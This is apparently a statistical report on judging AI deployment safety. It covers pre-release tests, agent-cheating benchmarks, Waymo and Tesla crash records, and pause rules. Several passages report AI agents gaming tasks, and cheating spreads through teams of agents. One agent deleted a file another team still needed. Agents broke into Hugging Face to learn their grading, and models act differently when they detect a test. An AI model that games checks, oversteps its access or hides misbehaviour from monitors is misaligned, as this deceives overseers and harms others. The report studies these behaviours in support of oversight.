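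The simulation has an advantage over ordinary tests, which models often recognise as tests. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled simulated conversations as tests at close to the rate for real ones. If a model acts more carefully when it detects a test, its test results no longer reliably predict its later misbehaviour.

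Pre-release tests are still unlikely to detect very rare failures. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of conversations, roughly the lowest rate they could expect to detect, and their audit after release found none. The rule for clean records gives the same limit for 100,000 conversations without a case. A service with 100 million conversations a day could have up to 3,000 cases a day without exceeding that limit. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

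Outside auditors, who lack the company's records, can run a less accurate version of the test. With a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. AI agents are harder to simulate because they edit files and call other software. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so the researchers used a second AI model to imitate those systems' responses.

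### Failures of kinds nobody has seen

A developer can fix the failures that testing reveals, but still needs to know how likely the next session is to reveal a new kind. I. J. Good published the classic estimate in 1953, drawing on a similar problem in ecology. Naturalists who have seen many species only once have probably missed many others. The chance that the next observation is a new species is roughly the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 1,000 test sessions include 30 kinds of failure that occurred only once, the chance of a new kind in the next session is about 3%.

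The usual margins of error for that estimate hold only if the developer fixed the number of sessions in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* removes that restriction by using the betting method behind e-values. Suppose a developer wants to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in a session is below 10%. In the simplest version, a bettor's money is multiplied by 1.1 after each session without such a failure and by 0.1 after each session with one. The developer can make the claim once the money reaches 20 times the stake, the same threshold as for other e-values. If no new kind of failure appears, that takes 32 sessions.

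A bettor who started on the first day would lose almost everything, because early testing keeps turning up new failures. The full method therefore spreads the money over bets of different sizes that start at different times. The researchers tested it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had found 538 kinds of failure. The true chance of a new kind of failure began at about 15% and fell slowly. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that this chance was below 10%. A cheaper version, which uses a less reliable judge and checks only some of its labels, needed 896 checked labels but 8,943 sessions.

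A limit of 10% is far too high for serious harm, because a company with 1,000 sessions a day could still see a new kind of failure in up to 100 of them on the first day. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take at least 300,000 sessions, even if none of them revealed anything new. The method also counts a formatting error and a deleted database equally. The researchers point out that if an extremely unlikely failure could do unlimited harm, no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm from unseen failures.

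### Rates too low to sample directly

Estimating a failure rate to within about 10% requires observing about 100 failures. If a model fails once in 100,000 uses, direct testing therefore needs about 10 million runs. Rare-event simulation needs fewer runs because it concentrates them where failures are likely, then corrects the estimate for that oversampling.

Importance sampling does this by testing risky situations more often than they occur in use. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is about drug doses, and testers run 100,000 conversations, half of them about doses. If 10 of the 50,000 dose conversations go wrong, the failure rate among them is 1 in 5,000. Since dose conversations make up a thousandth of real use, they contribute 1 failure per 5 million conversations, a rate that direct testing could hardly have measured. But this method gives little information about failures in situations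 the testers did not think were risky.

Subset simulation instead approaches the failure in stages. Testers draw 20,000 inputs, score each by how close it comes to causing a failure, and keep the closest tenth. They then vary those to generate 20,000 new inputs, rejecting any that score below the previous cut-off, and again keep the closest tenth. Five stages reach a probability of 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000, with 100,000 runs instead of 10 million.

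This approach depends on the score. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) derive it from a model's internal representations of known failures and normal cases, so nobody has to design one by hand. They used the method to estimate how often jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, would succeed in a population made up mostly of ordinary users. When at least 1 in 1,000 users was an attacker, the estimates differed from the reference values by an average of 2.6%. The reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the match is less precise than it looks.

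Both methods need some idea of which inputs are likely to cause failures. If a model fails only when the input contains one secret phrase, no other input comes close to causing a failure, so the stages don't help find it. The estimate also depends on the assumed mix of users, because a service that attracts twice as many attackers will have roughly twice as many successful attacks.

### What a cheating score shows about harm

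Regulators may want to use published test scores when they lack incident records. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

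Telling these two rates apart, with the usual 5% false alarms and 80% power, requires this many independent runs of each model:

runs = 2.49² × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

If p₁ is 0.008 and p₂ is 0.041, each model needs about 270 runs. The first model would cheat in about 2 of its runs and the second in about 11.

Runs of the same scenario are not independent, because a scenario that tempts a model once will probably tempt it again. Their value depends on the correlation between runs of one scenario:

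equivalent independent runs = runs / (1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × correlation)

The table applies this to a test with 25 scenarios.

| Correlation within a scenario | Value of 20 runs per scenario (500 in total) | Value of unlimited runs per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | Unlimited |
| 0.05 | 256 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 172 | 250 |
| 0.3 | 75 | 83 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |

If the correlation is above about 0.09, no number of repeats can match 270 independent runs, so the tester has to write more scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4.0%, so a single scenario could account for nearly all of the difference between 0.8% and 4.1%.

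Faisal gives Opus 5.5 a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. If that is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. With 140 runs of each model, the comparison would have only about 56% power. Gray Swan can do somewhat better by comparing the models scenario by scenario, which removes differences in difficulty. The gap between 0.8% and the 62.8% of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

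Even a real difference in cheating is only indirect evidence about harm. Some cheats only fool an automatic check, while others do damage, as when an agent in one of Gray Swan's scenarios had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The scenarios also give agents an opportunity to cheat, and nobody knows how often such opportunities arise in a particular company's work.

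Cheating rates also change with the instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models the same cybersecurity tasks with different prompts. The strictest warnings against cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, though four models cheated more when warned. That nearly fourfold drop is almost as large as the fivefold gap between 0.8% and 4.1%. Automated monitors also miss some cheating, so the UK AI Security Institute treats its measured rates as lower bounds. If a monitor misses more of one model's cheating than another's, the two models could even be ranked in the wrong order.

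Working in teams can change the rate much more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that runs agents in teams therefore cannot assume that they will cheat as rarely as they did when tested alone.

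A regulator who wants to rely on test scores should check them against incidents from models already in use, as Williams and colleagues did with their forecasts. If a fivefold difference in cheating led to a fivefold difference in incidents, the regulator would need only about 12 incidents in total from two equally used products for an 80% chance of confirming the difference.

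## What robotaxi crash records can show

Robotaxis are among the few AI systems with public records of both incidents and how much they are used. US companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo also publishes its mileage. Waymo's record is long enough to show that its cars have a lower crash rate than human drivers on city streets, including for crashes that cause serious injury. It is still unclear whether their rate of fatal crashes is also lower. Tesla's record is too short and too poorly documented to show how its robotaxis compare with Waymo's or with human drivers.

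The human crash rate serves here as the tolerable rate, but other choices are possible. It includes crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a robotaxi could have a lower crash rate and still drive worse than a careful person.

### 64 crashes instead of 203

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by US car insurers. In 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

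At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 4.06 × 50, or about 203, crashes. If that were their true average, the chance of 64 or fewer would be less than 1 in 10^29. Clustering could not explain the gap either. With a dispersion of 3.1, as in the earlier example, the record would be equivalent to about 21 independent crashes when 65 were expected, and the chance of so few would still be below one in a billion. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate is 25% to 40% of the human rate.

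The figure of 203 expected crashes depends slightly on how the cities are weighted. The human average gives more weight to cities where people drive more. Weighting the cities by Waymo's driving instead gives 192, and matching the years as well gives 206.

The researchers are independent of Waymo, but the crash reports and the mileage both come from the company. Exaggerated mileage could explain the whole gap in crash rates only if Waymo had driven 16 million miles and reported 50 million.

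### What the record shows about deaths

NHTSA's data include no fatal crash involving a Waymo car during those 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have averaged 1.1 fatal crashes and had a 33% chance of none. The national death rate in the RAND study would give about 0.5 deaths, partly because it includes freeways and counts people killed instead of vehicles involved. With either figure, the lack of fatal crashes is almost no evidence about deaths.

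Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the human rate from the IIHS study, they would have averaged 6 fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but its figures imply three crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed. If at most one of those was fatal, the record rules out the human rate at 95% confidence. If two or three were fatal, it does not, because a fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer fatal crashes 6% of the time and three or fewer 15% of the time.

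Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths, and an exact calculation narrowly supports this. If the cars' true rate of fatal crashes is a fifth of the human rate, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power needs about 286 million miles. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it has probably passed that distance since June. If the true rate is half the human rate, the test needs about 880 million miles.

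*From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) warns that results for milder crashes may not predict severe ones, because the types of crash differ. The researchers, who all work for Waymo, found that fatal crashes more often involve a single vehicle, a pedestrian or cyclist, or vehicles travelling in opposite directions than milder ones do. Waymo's cars had 2 single-vehicle crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had 72, and 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians instead of 93. But they had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected, and that difference could easily be chance.

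### What else could explain the gap

#### Which crashes count

The IIHS comparison depends most on how a crash is defined. Companies had to report almost any contact during those years, while more than half of crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each company report and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Of the 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars on public roads, they judged 25 reportable and 39 possibly reportable. They counted both groups to be cautious.

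| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Compared with the 203 expected for human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All driverless crashes on public roads | 372 | 83% more |
| Reportable or possibly reportable | 64 | 68% fewer |
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 88% fewer |

The crash rate in Waymo's raw reports is nearly twice the rate for human drivers in police records, but police records omit many human crashes. The two rates would be equal if people reported 55% of these crashes to the police. The researchers estimate that people report 17%, which would make the human rate higher than Waymo's.

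The researchers checked their judgments against what the companies' reports said about the police. Across all the companies, the police had some involvement in 16% of the crashes judged not reportable, 42% of those judged possibly reportable and 68% of those judged clearly reportable. The researchers conclude that their method probably overstates how many crashes people would report. The percentages don't quite support that, because most crashes were judged not reportable. Together, the percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, compared with the 159 that the researchers counted. If the same percentages apply to Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of their crashes, which is still 59% below 203.

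Another common mistake is to count collisions for human drivers but crashed vehicles for robotaxis. When two human drivers hit each other, there is one collision but two crashed vehicles. Waymo notes that the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi company's crashes with the lower figure makes its cars look about 1.8 times worse than they are.

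#### Roads and speeds

Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study, so the researchers excluded freeways from the human figures too. Scanlon and colleagues report that US death rates per mile are 2.7 times higher on other roads than on freeways. A human average that includes freeways would therefore be too low for a fair comparison with a fleet that only uses city streets. The study's results can't show how safe the cars will be on freeways.

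The remaining roads still differed in speed limit. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. None of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was above 45 mph, compared with 20% of human crashes. The researchers could not adjust for this because no mileage figures exist by speed limit.

We can put an upper limit on this problem, though. Suppose we remove every human crash on a road where the speed limit is above 45 mph or unknown, but keep all the miles that people drove on those roads. This makes human drivers look much safer than they are. The expected number of crashes falls from 203 to 115, and Waymo's 64 is still 44% lower. Faster roads therefore cannot explain the whole gap, although they may explain some of it.

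#### The choice of area

The benchmark also depends on how an analyst draws a city's boundaries. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The company uses county data and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. It also raises the human figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. Without that adjustment its benchmark would be about 4.6, so most of the difference comes from the choice of area.

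Waymo's approach probably matches the conditions its cars face more closely, but it gives the company more choices. Its cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco when measured against Waymo's own benchmark, but the same Waymo rate would be only 47% lower than the IIHS benchmark. The IIHS comparison is unfair to Waymo because the company counts every alleged injury, while the IIHS benchmark includes only crashes reported to the police. When Teoh and colleagues applied the same standard to both, they found a reduction of about 76%.

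#### Fault and empty cars

Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. The 203 crashes expected for human drivers include those that were someone else's fault, so they should be compared with all 64 rather than just those 10. Counting every crash also includes cases where a car brakes so abruptly that another hits it from behind, even if the law blames the other driver.

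Fault is still useful for checking whether the gap is real. Missing reports would probably reduce every type of crash by a similar amount, while better driving should mostly reduce the crashes that a driver can prevent. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, a difference that is not quite statistically significant. This pattern is more consistent with better driving than with missing reports.

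Empty cars make injury comparisons harder because fewer people are at risk in a crash. The Waymo car was occupied in 33 of the 64 crashes, and the researchers recorded an injury or an unknown outcome in 15 of those, compared with 6 of the 31 crashes with an empty car. If the car had been occupied in all 64 crashes, the same rate as in the occupied cars would have given about 29 crashes with an injury or an unknown outcome. Human drivers would have had about 75 injury crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's total would still be about 60% lower.

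### The different result in Austin

Austin was the only city in the IIHS study where Waymo's cars had a higher crash rate than human drivers, at 3.60 per million miles compared with 3.48. But Waymo's rate came from only 2 crashes in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have averaged 1.93 over the same distance. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate.

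The result could occur even if Waymo's cars were as good in Austin as elsewhere. If they had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, they would average 0.6 crashes over that distance and have two or more about 12% of the time. With four cities in the study, a result like this in one of the smaller samples is not surprising. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also notes that the Austin sample was small.

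More driving has since largely settled the question. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin, 38 times as far as in the IIHS study. Waymo's figures imply 11 injury crashes there, compared with about 68 for human drivers over the same distance. These are not the same crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, but a gap this wide would be extremely unlikely if Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers there.

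The San Francisco result warrants more caution than the city's larger sample suggests. In the IIHS study, Waymo had 25 crashes there, compared with 38 expected. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 1.4% of the time, which is reasonable evidence of a difference but much weaker than the result for all four cities together.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's page covers more than five times as many miles as the IIHS study. It gives reductions and rates but not most of the crash totals, so the Waymo counts in this table are calculated from those reductions and rates.

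| Type of crash | Source | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable | Teoh and colleagues | 64 | 203 | 68% fewer |
| Any injury | Teoh and colleagues | 14 | 75 | 81% fewer |
| Any injury | Waymo | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

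The two sources agree closely on injuries, but partly by coincidence, since they define injury crashes differently and use different benchmarks. Without Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes by human drivers, its reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. The airbag figures are a useful check because Waymo makes no such adjustment to them, and because an airbag inflates whether or not anyone is in the car.

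The estimates have also stayed steady as the cars have driven farther. In March 2026, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. Both versions of the page imply three serious crashes, although the number expected for human drivers rose from 38 to 58. Some of that apparent improvement could come from delays, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only after a police report confirms it. But more than 40 serious crashes would have to be missing before chance could explain the gap.

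Waymo combines all versions of its software in these figures because separating them would leave too few crashes for each version. As a result, a bad recent update could be hard to see.

### Tesla's record

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a human safety monitor in each car, and started removing the monitors in January 2026. The crash reports come from NHTSA under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which does not require companies to report mileage.

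Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 43 crashes in these reports, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without one. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, which gives about 12 reported crashes per million miles (95% confidence interval 7.7 to 17.9).

#### Safety monitors and missing miles

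The record with monitors is harder to use. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January, or 17.5 per million miles, with an interval from 9.6 to 29.4. The mileage is also uncertain. Electrek (2026) reported about 500,000 miles through November 2025, while Fortune reported 700,000. Nine of the 14 crashes had happened by then, so the rate was either 18 or 13 per million miles, depending on which mileage is right.

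A monitor can also prevent crashes that the software would have caused, so this rate measures the software and the human together and is weak evidence of how the cars would have done alone. The driverless rate is lower, but the intervals overlap widely, and the cars, software and streets may all have changed in the meantime.

Remote drivers cause a similar problem. Motorhead found five crashes while a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely, three of them after Tesla began removing monitors. These crashes count against Tesla's safety policy, which includes the rules for remote driving, but they are weak evidence about how well the software drives.

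#### Rising crashes and rising mileage

Tesla's driverless cars had 3 reported crashes a month from May to July 2026, then 9 in August and 6 in September. Their mileage grew even faster, so the increase in crashes does not support Motorhead's view that the cars are becoming less safe. According to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, the cumulative distance grew about eightfold in the third quarter. That implies about 250,000 driverless miles by the end of June and 1.75 million in the next three months, so the crash rate fell from about 24 per million miles to about 10. The fall could be due to chance, because the earlier period had only 6 crashes, but there is no sign that the rate rose.

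In July, Tesla told investors that its driverless cars had gone more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", as Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Motorhead counted six reported crashes involving those cars by the end of June, so the claim depends on what "notable" means. Even a record with no crashes would have shown little, because human drivers in Austin would average 1.3 police-reported crashes over that distance and have none 27% of the time.

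#### Comparisons with human drivers and Waymo

News reports have compared Tesla's early record of 14 crashes in 800,000 miles with Tesla's own figure for human drivers, one crash per 229,000 miles, or with a national average of one per 500,000. Tesla's crash rate is about four times the first figure and nine times the second. Chance cannot explain differences that large, but the way crashes are counted might. The national figure is close to the rate that counts each collision once, rather than once per vehicle involved, and neither comparison excludes minor crashes that an ordinary driver would not report.

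Some of Tesla's reports show why the details of each crash matter. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a car that drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph. A passenger later said they had sought medical care, so the official data list a minor injury with hospitalization. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) lists eight crashes in two months for Tesla's newest robotaxi. But only four of these happened while the car was operating as a driverless taxi, all at about 5 mph or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Both injury crashes happened in tests with a driver on board.

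Human drivers in Austin would have averaged about 7 police-reported crashes over the 2 million miles that Tesla's driverless cars drove. Tesla's cars match that rate if people would have reported 7 of their 24 crashes to the police. If the share is 17%, as it was for Waymo, only about 4 would have been reported. Tesla's share is probably higher, because NHTSA has since stopped requiring reports of some of the most minor crashes. Finding the true share would require sorting Tesla's crash reports as Teoh and colleagues sorted Waymo's, but TechSpot notes that Tesla heavily redacted its early reports.

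The closest comparison with Waymo uses the 372 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted before judging which were reportable, or 7.4 per million miles. At that rate, Tesla's cars would have had about 15 crashes instead of 24, and chance would produce 24 or more only about 2% of the time. However, the researchers had already removed about a quarter of the original reports because the events were not real crashes, happened off public roads, or occurred when the automation was not engaged. If a quarter of Tesla's reports were also removed, 18 would remain, and a fleet with Waymo's rate would have at least that many about a quarter of the time. The change in NHTSA's rules, on the other hand, should have lowered Tesla's count, making its cars look safer in this comparison. These records give some reason to suspect that Tesla's cars crash more often than Waymo's, but they do not establish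 it.

There is even less injury data to compare. Motorhead mentions one injury crash among the 24, which gives an interval for the injury crash rate from almost zero to 2.8 per million miles. That interval includes both Waymo's rate of 0.67 and the IIHS figure of 1.44 for human drivers in Austin.

### Verdicts by severity

The table shows the distance needed for a one-time test of whether a fleet's crash rate is below the human rate, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. That distance depends on how much safer the cars really are, so the table gives two cases. The human rates for police-reportable and fatal crashes come from Teoh and colleagues, as does the rate for Tesla's injury crashes. The other rates come from Waymo.

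| Fleet and type of crash | Driverless miles available | Miles needed if the true rate is half the human rate | Miles needed if it is a fifth | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, police-reportable | 50 million | 4.8 million | 1.6 million | Below the human rate |
| Waymo, any injury | 271 million | 5.2 million | 1.7 million | Below the human rate |
| Waymo, airbag deployed | 271 million | 12 million | 3.9 million | Below the human rate |
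| Waymo, serious injury or death | 271 million | 91 million | 29 million | Below the human rate |
| Waymo, death | 271 million | 880 million | 286 million | Open, but below the human rate if at most one crash was fatal |
| Tesla, police-reportable | 2 million | 5.6 million | 1.8 million | Unknown until someone sorts the reports |
| Tesla, any injury | 2 million | 14 million | 4.4 million | Too few miles |
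| Tesla, death | 2 million | 880 million | 286 million | Almost no evidence |

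## Deciding whether to continue, restrict or stop deployment

Waymo's record on deaths and Tesla's record on injuries are too short to support a statistical conclusion, but regulators still have to decide whether the cars may keep driving. Letting a system run while more data come in is also a decision, and people may get hurt in the meantime. A regulator can decide well without statistical significance, but needs to know how likely the policy is to be flawed and how bad each possible mistake would be.

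### When a pause is worth its cost

Suppose the regulator can either let the company's system run for another year or pause it. Let B be the benefit of a year's use and h the harm from one incident, both in dollars. The year is worth B − 2h under a sound policy and B − 4h under a flawed one. If p is the probability of a flaw, the average is B − 2h − p × 2h. A pause brings neither benefit nor harm, so it is worth zero. The regulator should therefore pause if:

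p × 2h > B − 2h

The left side is the probability of a flaw multiplied by the harm from the 2 extra incidents it would cause each year. The right side is the net benefit lost by pausing, which is the benefit of a year under a sound policy minus the harm from its 2 incidents.

A regulator who saw a 10% chance of a flaw before the bad year would see a 32% chance after it. Continuing deployment would then cause an expected 0.65 avoidable incidents a year. If each incident does $10 million of harm, a pause is worthwhile if it costs less than $6.5 million a year.

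The table expresses the harm of a pause as an equivalent number of incidents, so a value of 1 means that losing the system for a year is as bad as one more incident. The last three columns show the decision after 5 incidents in a year.

| Cost of a year's pause | Pause if the probability of a flaw is above | Prior of 1% (now 4%) | Prior of 10% (now 32%) | Prior of 50% (now 81%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
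| 0.05 incidents | 2.5% | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| 0.5 incidents | 25% | Continue | Pause | Pause |
| 1 incident | 50% | Continue | Continue | Pause |
| 1.8 incidents | 90% | Continue | Continue | Continue |

A regulator who waits until a flaw is 95% probable before pausing a system treats a year's pause as being as bad as 1.9 incidents. That may be right for a hospital system that saves lives every day, but it is hard to defend for a system that only adds convenience. A statistically significant result does not always justify a pause. Six incidents would have been significant at the 5% level, but they would raise a 1% prior probability of a flaw to only 8%, so a year's pause would prevent an expected 0.16 incidents.

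A pause in deployment mostly hurts the company and its customers, while incidents may mostly harm other people. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore continue deployment for too long, even if it agrees with the regulator about how likely a flaw is.

#### Partial restrictions

The regulator can often restrict the system instead of stopping it, for example by switching off one feature or excluding the riskiest uses. Suppose a full pause does as much harm as 1 incident a year, and a restriction would prevent half of the avoidable incidents while doing 30% as much harm as the pause. At a 32% probability of a flaw, the full pause would prevent an expected 0.65 incidents a year, which is too few to justify its harm. The restriction is just worthwhile, because it would prevent an expected 0.32 incidents a year and do as much harm as 0.3.

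With these figures, the regulator should restrict the system once the probability of a flaw passes 30%. Going from the restriction to a full stop would prevent the other half of the avoidable incidents but add the remaining 70% of the cost, so it makes sense only when the probability of a flaw is above 70%.

#### When the alternative is more dangerous

The calculation so far assumes that nobody gets hurt while the system is off, but customers would go back to whatever they used before. At a 32% probability of a flaw, the company's system should average 2.65 incidents a year. If customers would have 3 incidents a year doing the same work by hand, withdrawing the system would add 0.35 incidents a year and lose its other benefits.

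On Waymo's own benchmark, human drivers would have about 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. If a pause kept the cars from driving 50 million miles and all the passengers switched to human drivers, there would be about 155 extra injury crashes. Even if a software fault doubled Waymo's injury rate, it would still be 64% below the human rate.

That would not excuse leaving the fault in place. If Waymo could go back to the previous version of its software, keeping the faulty version would cause about 0.7 avoidable injury crashes per million miles. The regulator should compare the system with the best available alternative, which is often an earlier version.

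### What waiting for more data is worth

Waiting is useful only if the new data could change the decision. Suppose a pause does as much harm as 1 incident a year, and the regulator initially put the probability of a flaw at 1%. Only 8 or more incidents in the second year would justify a pause, and the chance of that is about 1 in 300. The regulator should let the system continue because a flaw is improbable, not because another year of data is likely to change the decision.

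Waiting is worth more when the decision is close. Suppose pausing does as much harm as 0.5 incidents a year, the probability of a flaw is 32%, and the decision covers the next five years. The table adds up the avoidable incidents and the harm from any pauses.

| Plan | Average loss over five years, in incidents |
|---|---|
| Continue throughout | 3.2 |
| Pause throughout | 2.5 |
| Continue for a year, then pause if there were 3 or more incidents | 2.2 |
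| Pause for three months while auditors find out for certain, then resume or stay paused | 0.9 |

Waiting a year is better than pausing for the whole period, but only because the period is long. In the first year, continuing causes 0.15 more loss than pausing. Using the data then reduces loss by about 0.11 a year, so the system has to stay relevant for at least another 16 months to make up the difference, and many AI models are out of date by then.

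The audit does much better because it provides evidence without anyone having to get hurt. Real audits are less reliable than this one, but the comparison suggests that a regulator should look for other evidence before waiting for more incidents.

### Writing a stopping rule before release

After a bad year, the company has customers who depend on the system and managers who have defended it. A rule that everyone accepted before release leaves less room to argue about what the incident record means. The rule should state what triggers action, who decides, what restrictions are available and what would allow the system to return to service.

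#### Triggers

The regulator can turn the thresholds into incident counts. With a 10% prior, passing 30% requires a likelihood ratio of about 3.9, and passing 70% requires 21. For the company, that gives these limits:

| Time since release | Restrict at | Stop at |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 incidents | 6 incidents |
| 6 months | 4 incidents | 6 incidents |
| 1 year | 5 incidents | 8 incidents |
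| 2 years | 8 incidents | 11 incidents |

At most 26% of sound policies would ever trigger the restriction and at most 5% would ever trigger the stop, which follows from the betting argument behind e-values. The restriction can have a higher false-alarm rate because restricting a sound policy by mistake does less harm than stopping it. Once a restriction is in force, the regulator has to recalculate the limits, because the restricted system should have fewer incidents.

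Incident counts are useful only if someone notices the incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. OpenAI learned of the breach a week later, according to Fortune (2026). According to a commentary on Anthropic's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company overlooked a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks for eleven months. A stopping rule should therefore treat a monitoring failure as a trigger in its own right, since the record for that period may show no incidents only because nobody detected them.

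#### Who decides

Someone who would not lose money or status from a pause should make the decision, and the rule should state what happens if that person cannot be reached. A company can also change its rule. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute over one such change. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

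Flexibility is valuable because nobody can foresee every situation before release. But a company is not bound by a rule if it can rewrite the rule when it applies. One compromise is to let the company depart from the rule only if an outside body agrees and the company publishes its reasons.

#### Conditions for return

A paused system can't cause incidents, so their absence during the pause is no evidence that the problem is gone. The case for resuming deployment has to rest on evidence that the fix worked. Suppose the regulator stopped the system when the probability of a flaw was 70% and will allow full use again once it is below 30%. The regulator then has to be at least 57% confident that the fix worked, and more confident if the fix might have introduced new problems.

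After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and held back some larger runs until it had set higher requirements for them. It restarted one large run on August 28. Resuming training in steps limits the harm if the fixes fail, but OpenAI set the new requirements itself while also wanting to restart.

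### What a staged release can and cannot teach

Many developers release a system to a small group first, but this limits harm less than it seems to if they plan to detect flaws by counting incidents. Under a flawed policy, Wald's test takes an average of about 2.5 years at full use, with 5 avoidable incidents in that time. At a tenth of the use, it takes 25 years, with the same number of avoidable incidents.

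A small release limits harm when evidence depends on the passage of time rather than the amount of use. If incident reports take six months to arrive and a flawed policy at full use causes an average of 1 avoidable incident in that time, the same policy at a tenth of full use would cause an average of 0.1. A small release also limits harm while auditors finish their work.

Staging is also good at catching gross errors. The table shows the chance of at least one incident during a three-month stage.

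| Share of full use | Sound policy | Twice the tolerable rate | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 100% | 39% | 63% | 99% | Over 99% |

At a tenth of full use, a policy with 100 times the tolerable incident rate would almost certainly cause at least one incident within three months, and would cause about 5 on average instead of the 50 expected at full use. A policy with twice the tolerable rate would have no incidents 90% of the time. An early stage without incidents therefore justifies a somewhat larger release, but is only weak evidence that the rate is below twice the tolerable level.

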